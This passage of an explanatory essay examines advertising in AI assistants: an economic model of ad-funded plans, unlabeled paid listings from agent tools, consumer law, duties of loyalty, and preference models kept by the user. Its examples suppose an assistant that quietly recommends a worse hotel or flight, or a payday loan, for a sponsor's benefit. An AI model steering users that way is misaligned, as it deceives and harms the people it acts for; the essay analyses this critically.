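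In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model a single company that sets the quality, price and amount of advertising of each of its plans. Without advertising, the company would offer nothing useful to the people who value the service least, because customers willing to pay more would switch from the expensive plan to a good cheap one. Advertising revenue can make it profitable to serve these people anyway. Some of them gain, but users of the other plans lose, including those who see no advertisements.

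Paying customers lose because their alternative gets worse. Suppose the ad-free plan is worth 30 a month to Alice, and a middle plan is worth 18 and costs 10. The middle plan would leave her 8 ahead, so the company can charge at most 22 for the ad-free plan before she switches. If advertising lowers the middle plan's worth to 14 and its price stays the same, it would leave her only 4 ahead, and the company could charge up to 26 for the same ad-free plan.

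In some versions of the model, consumers as a group do best under a moderate limit on advertising. Such a limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, while a complete ban would remove the money that pays for them. The model assumes a monopoly, and competition between vendors would presumably hold down the price of the ad-free plan. The model also treats the harm of advertising as a loss of quality. Someone who takes out a payday loan on an assistant's advice has lost much more than part of a chat's value, so the argument that advertising widens access is weakest for the people it is meant to help. The argument does support OpenAI's offer of a free plan without advertisements, which has fewer messages and lacks some tools.

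### Disclosure and consumer law

Disclosure is the usual remedy, but many people overlook labels, and those who see them may follow the recommendation anyway. Disclosure is weaker still when an assistant does the shopping. Agents often find products by calling outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and some of these tools return paid listings. Pouryousef's team searched for such tools in November 2026. They made up only 0.57% of 101,363 open services, but just 9.3% of the advertisements they returned had an explicit label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. Even when an advertisement is labeled, the label is part of the text the model reads, and Alice learns of it only if the model passes it on.

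In this case, Alice and Rob's vendor might both be unaware that somebody paid for the result. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that each listing carry a separate record of who paid, why it appeared and where its link leads. The user's software would display it regardless of what the model wrote. The tools' operators would have to supply the record, but they inserted most of the advertisements whose origin the researchers could trace, and they have little reason to draw attention to them.

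Consumer law already covers much of the behaviour in the flight experiments. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive advertising, which can include presenting a paid ranking as objective. Wu's team think that concealing a sponsorship might break these rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires each advertisement to be labelled as one and to disclose who is behind it and why the user is seeing it. It also bans interfaces that seriously distort people's choices. Liu points out that these laws identify the harm but set no test for measuring it. A regulator would have trouble proving that a single sentence of advice was biased, but 1,000 paired trials with the sponsor switched at random could establish whether the system's advice is biased.

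### Duties of loyalty

The law holds some advisers to a stricter standard than honesty. A lawyer or a doctor is a *fiduciary*, someone who must put the client's interests first, and a human agent generally may not take a secret commission on a deal made for someone else. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed treating companies that collect large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries". He argues that they should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty because people depend on them, reveal a great deal to them and can't easily check what they do, much as with a doctor. An assistant with years of notes about Alice fits Balkin's description better than a search engine does, because it also gives her advice and acts for her.

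In the best-known criticism, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a business that depends on targeted advertising can't be loyal to the people it targets. They also think a vague duty could give dominant companies a respectable title and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as limiting their power or changing how they earn money. Balkin replies that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would come before their duties to shareholders.

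That answer seems sound, but it does not resolve the objection about business models. A strict duty of loyalty would require *w* to be zero in everything Rob recommends. A vendor that sells subscriptions could accept this, and OpenAI's separation of answers from advertisements is an attempt to meet it while still selling advertising. A travel site that depends on commissions could not accept it unless every hotel paid the same rate. Such a site would be better suited to a weaker duty to disclose the commission and never recommend an option that the vendor knows is worse for the user. The preference model would then be evidence of what the vendor knew. If Rob's own estimate put the Garden 8 ahead of the Station for Alice, and Rob recommended the Station, the vendor would struggle to claim that this was a mistake.

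### Preference models that the user holds

Alice could also keep the preference model herself. Her notes would stay on her device, or with a company she pays only to keep them. Rob's vendor would receive only a request for rooms near the venue on certain dates and would return a list. Her software would then rank the list using her weights for quiet and distance. The vendor would no longer choose *w* for the ranking, and it would have no detailed profile to help it find substitutions she wouldn't notice. She could also change vendors without losing her notes.

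This protects the ranking, but the vendor can still leave options off the list. If it omits the flight worth 100 to Alice, even a perfect model of her preferences will pick the one worth 60. She therefore needs lists from several sellers, but many websites block automated visitors. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people should ordinarily be entitled to use online services through an agent they have authorised, and that a platform should have to justify any restriction by showing a concrete or reasonably expected harm. In return, the agent would have to disclose whom it acts for and its purpose. This disclosure would also help Alice, because her assistant couldn't secretly act for someone else as well.

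Her requests would also reveal some of what is in the notes. A vendor that sees her ask for step-free rooms on every trip will soon work out why, and her bookings show roughly what she is willing to pay. She can limit this by asking for a broad list and having her own software narrow it, though the search will take longer.

The company that writes and maintains the ranking software will have its own interests too. Comparison sites played a similar role in the market for flights. Maier's team expect new comparison sites to limit how much sponsored assistants can overcharge, but these sites often take commissions themselves. Alice can choose a company whose income comes from her, and occasionally test its software by ranking a few hotels herself before she looks at its ranking.
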